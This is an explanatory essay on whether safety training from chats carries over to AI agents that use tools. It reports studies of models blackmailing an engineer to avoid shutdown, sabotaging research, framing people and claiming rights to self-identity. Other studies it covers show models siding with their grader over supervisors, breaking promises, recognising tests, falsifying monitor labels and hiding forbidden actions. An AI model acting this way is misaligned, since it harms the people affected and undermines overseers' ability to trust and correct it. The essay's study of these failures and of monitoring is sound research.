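Even a test with pharmacists would cover only answers to questions. Assistants now also read email, edit files and run programs, often with nobody checking each step. A harmlessness score from chats is evidence about these tasks only if a model that behaves well in conversation also behaves well when it can act. So far, good behaviour has carried over inconsistently, and whether it does seems to depend a lot on what the model learned in chat training.

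### Stated wishes for power and survival

An early warning came from the 65 trait questions in the 2023 "good for humanity" experiments, in which the standard constitutional model narrowly led on harmlessness Elo. Kundu and colleagues chose questions that a fully trained helpful-only model repeatedly answered badly. The questions covered power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on having an identity.

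The constitutional model did somewhat better on these tests than the helpful-only model, so its harmlessness training had carried over a little. But Kundu and colleagues concluded that it "failed to adequately learn to avoid these traits". When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, the constitutional model typically answered that AI systems have "some basic rights" to define a sense of self. The good-for-humanity model with helpfulness data said it had no such rights.

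A quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts for all the models were about traits like these, so a lack of training on them doesn't explain the failure. The weak point was the constitutional model's preference model, which had been trained only on labels about helpfulness and conventional harm and evidently didn't penalise the worrying answers enough. It worked well on the kinds of harm that crowdworkers later tested.

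When Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes on trait labels, detection of most traits improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, but over the same range the models got worse at picking the answer that four crowdworkers had agreed was more harmless. Training on broad principles avoided this problem, and the largest good-for-humanity preference model recognised conventional harm better than one trained on human harmlessness labels.

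It's debatable how much a model's talk about power matters. Kundu and colleagues are concerned that a future system might choose its actions by writing out its reasoning, or might give feedback to other models. This concern doesn't assume that the models want anything. Some of their questions were also poor tests. The good-for-humanity models declined to express opinions at all, so when asked whether they would say various statements, they answered "no" to nearly everything, including a statement about welcoming immigrants. We therefore learn little from their "no" to a statement about seizing power.

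### Safety training that stayed in the chat window

Later tests gave the models tasks to carry out. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4, Anthropic's model family at the time, had used chats without tools.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this gap was largely responsible. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Some evidence for this is that, in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

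They then trained Sonnet 4 further on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 test-like cases in which the assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Test-like cases in which it also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
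| The same kind of cases, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The small effect of the plain test-like cases surprised the researchers, because every example showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. They had used a language model to filter out bad examples. When they filtered with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training instead, the result was even worse. They believe this preference model "was not well calibrated on what appropriate behavior looks like in this setting".

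This is about as close as the published evidence comes to showing an overseer fail outside the conditions in which it looked good. Anthropic had used the preference model to train a successful chat assistant, but the model was a poor guide to behaviour with tools. But Kutasov and colleagues don't say how much of the preference model's training data came from AI labels, so the failure can't be attributed specifically to AI feedback.

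The last row of the table is more encouraging. It covers training on chats in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, without using tools. Yet this training worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%. The step closely resembles the revisions in the first stage of Constitutional AI, so the result is decent evidence that AI supervision can teach something that carries over from conversation to action.

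In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary harmlessness chats gave a smaller gain, even though the tools were useless for the user's request, so variety in the training data itself seems to matter.

### Better test scores without better audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, kept separate from training, to look for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like cases improved results on the test but not on the audit. The model trained on the advice chats improved on both, and had the best overall audit result of the models they compared.

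They explain blackmail in one scenario as a symptom of a broader failure. A model can learn to resist a familiar temptation without learning why the behaviour is wrong, which leaves it with little guidance when the situation looks different. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included cases like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then only weak evidence about the broader failure.

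According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' internal workings, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests partly because it had become much better at recognising when someone was testing it. A low misalignment score could therefore reflect familiarity with the test, good behaviour only during testing, or real improvement.

The problem has persisted in later models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey begins with present-day reasons for concern, including cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

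*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a substantial counterexample. AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and tuned them on several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

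So training against tests doesn't always produce a narrow fix. Tuning on several benchmarks may make it harder for a model to succeed by learning the quirks of one. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already know how to measure, so the result is less reassuring about failures that have no benchmark.

### Models that side with their grader

A model might also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model's output, such as a preference model or a set of software tests. While the grader rewards good conduct, such a model behaves exactly like one that has learned good conduct, so ordinary scores cannot distinguish the two models.

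Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

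Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the main change is one copy's fall to 9%. An evaluator who tested only that copy would have seen a model that kept its promise 91% of the time, but much of that honesty apparently depended on the grader favouring it.

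The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because, if they had described only the grader, a well-meaning model might reasonably have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also repeated the exercise with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents.

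Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

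The o3 evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of them. The documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. These snapshots weren't the publicly released o3, so the figures don't measure how often a released assistant breaks promises.

In Constitutional AI, the preference model is the grader, and the principles behind it overlapped with the crowdworkers' instructions. A model that had learned to get high scores from the preference model would therefore tend to get high ratings from the crowdworkers too. Its harmlessness Elo would rise just as it would for a model that had learned to avoid harm, so rater scores may not distinguish the two.

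That probably isn't what happened in 2022. Højmark and colleagues reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent their grader in some way, and a 52-billion-parameter chat model may only have picked up habits that scored well. The worry is stronger for recent models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training.

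### What developers now measure

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None of them is a vote between two answers. The system cards for GPT-6.2, the reports that OpenAI publishes about a model's testing, cover whether the model

- bypasses explicit restrictions or attacks systems outside its task
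- hides obstacles that prevented it from finishing
- takes destructive actions, exposes sensitive data or exceeds its permissions
- carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents
- breaks OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec.

The last item most resembles a constitution because it scores the model against a written policy. Most of the others concern actions that a crowdworker would never see in an ordinary chat.

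In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues similarly relied mainly on fictional temptations, questions about the constitution and the automated audit. They didn't ask crowdworkers which model seemed more harmless. Anthropic still collects human preferences, but they are no longer its main evidence that a model is safe.

Tests of this newer kind can decide whether a model is released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI gave favourable user ratings more weight than expert testers' unease about GPT-4o. Side-by-side votes on single answers would have been unlikely to reveal that a model exceeds its authority, because models have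 very little authority in a chat.

The newer tests can also be unrealistic. OpenAI compared test results with conduct in real use and found that models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the reverse if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave. A chat harmlessness score would need the same comparison with real use before anyone used it to predict conduct at work.

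### When AI judges do both jobs

Automated audits are cheap and can cover far more situations than people could, but an AI judge often assigns the scores. If an AI judge also supplied the training signal, and both judges apply the same principles, the audit may miss the same problems that the training missed.

Suppose a model violates a principle in 10% of conversations, and the training judge detects only half of these violations. If training removes the ones it detects, the true rate falls to 5%, but an audit with the same judge would give a rate of zero. A second judge that also misses half of all violations, but independently of the first, would detect half of those remaining and give a rate of 2.5%. This would still underestimate the true rate, but it would show that some violations remain.

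*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that layered safeguards protect less when they tend to fail in the same cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. AI judges built from similar models and given the same constitution could easily be closer to the second situation.

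Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, provide an unusually clear example of the circle, along with some ways to weaken it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

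Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The model about to be trained supplied the scores and also ranked the answers used to estimate the weights. A bias in that model could therefore enter the reward through both the scores and the weights.

As a check, Gaebler and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those of outside reward models. On questions about helpfulness and harm, the rewards built with two of their three models agreed with the outside models about as often as the outside models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third model and on other subjects. Where the rankings agree, an error specific to these rewards is less likely, but all the reward models could still share one.

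By inspecting the explicit weights, the researchers found that sycophancy was being rewarded, which a single preference score would have hidden. When they penalised it instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions.

To score sycophancy, the grader compares the model's answer with a fresh answer to the same question asked without the user's opinion. If the substance differs, the opinion probably caused the change. An AI still makes the comparison, but spotting a change of substance is easier than deciding whether a single agreeable answer is sincere. Tests of what the model does can rely even less on judgement. In the promise-keeping task, the grader can mostly tell from a record of the model's tool use whether it broke its word.

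Researchers can also test their measurement methods on models with known faults. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether their method identified whom each model was trained to please. It mostly did, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They had reasons to attribute this to the model's training, but they could notice the discrepancy only because they knew whom the model was trained to please.

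AI monitors also need behavioural tests. Anthropic has built a benchmark from cases that expose monitors' blind spots. It has also described frontier models falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring, a problem that greater ability wouldn't fix in an AI judge.

Outside assessors can help if they choose their own tests. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's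 chief executive had promised.

Assessors inside or outside Anthropic who can read only a model's answers and written reasoning may miss more as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors could reveal that a model is attending to a grader even when its answer looks faultless.
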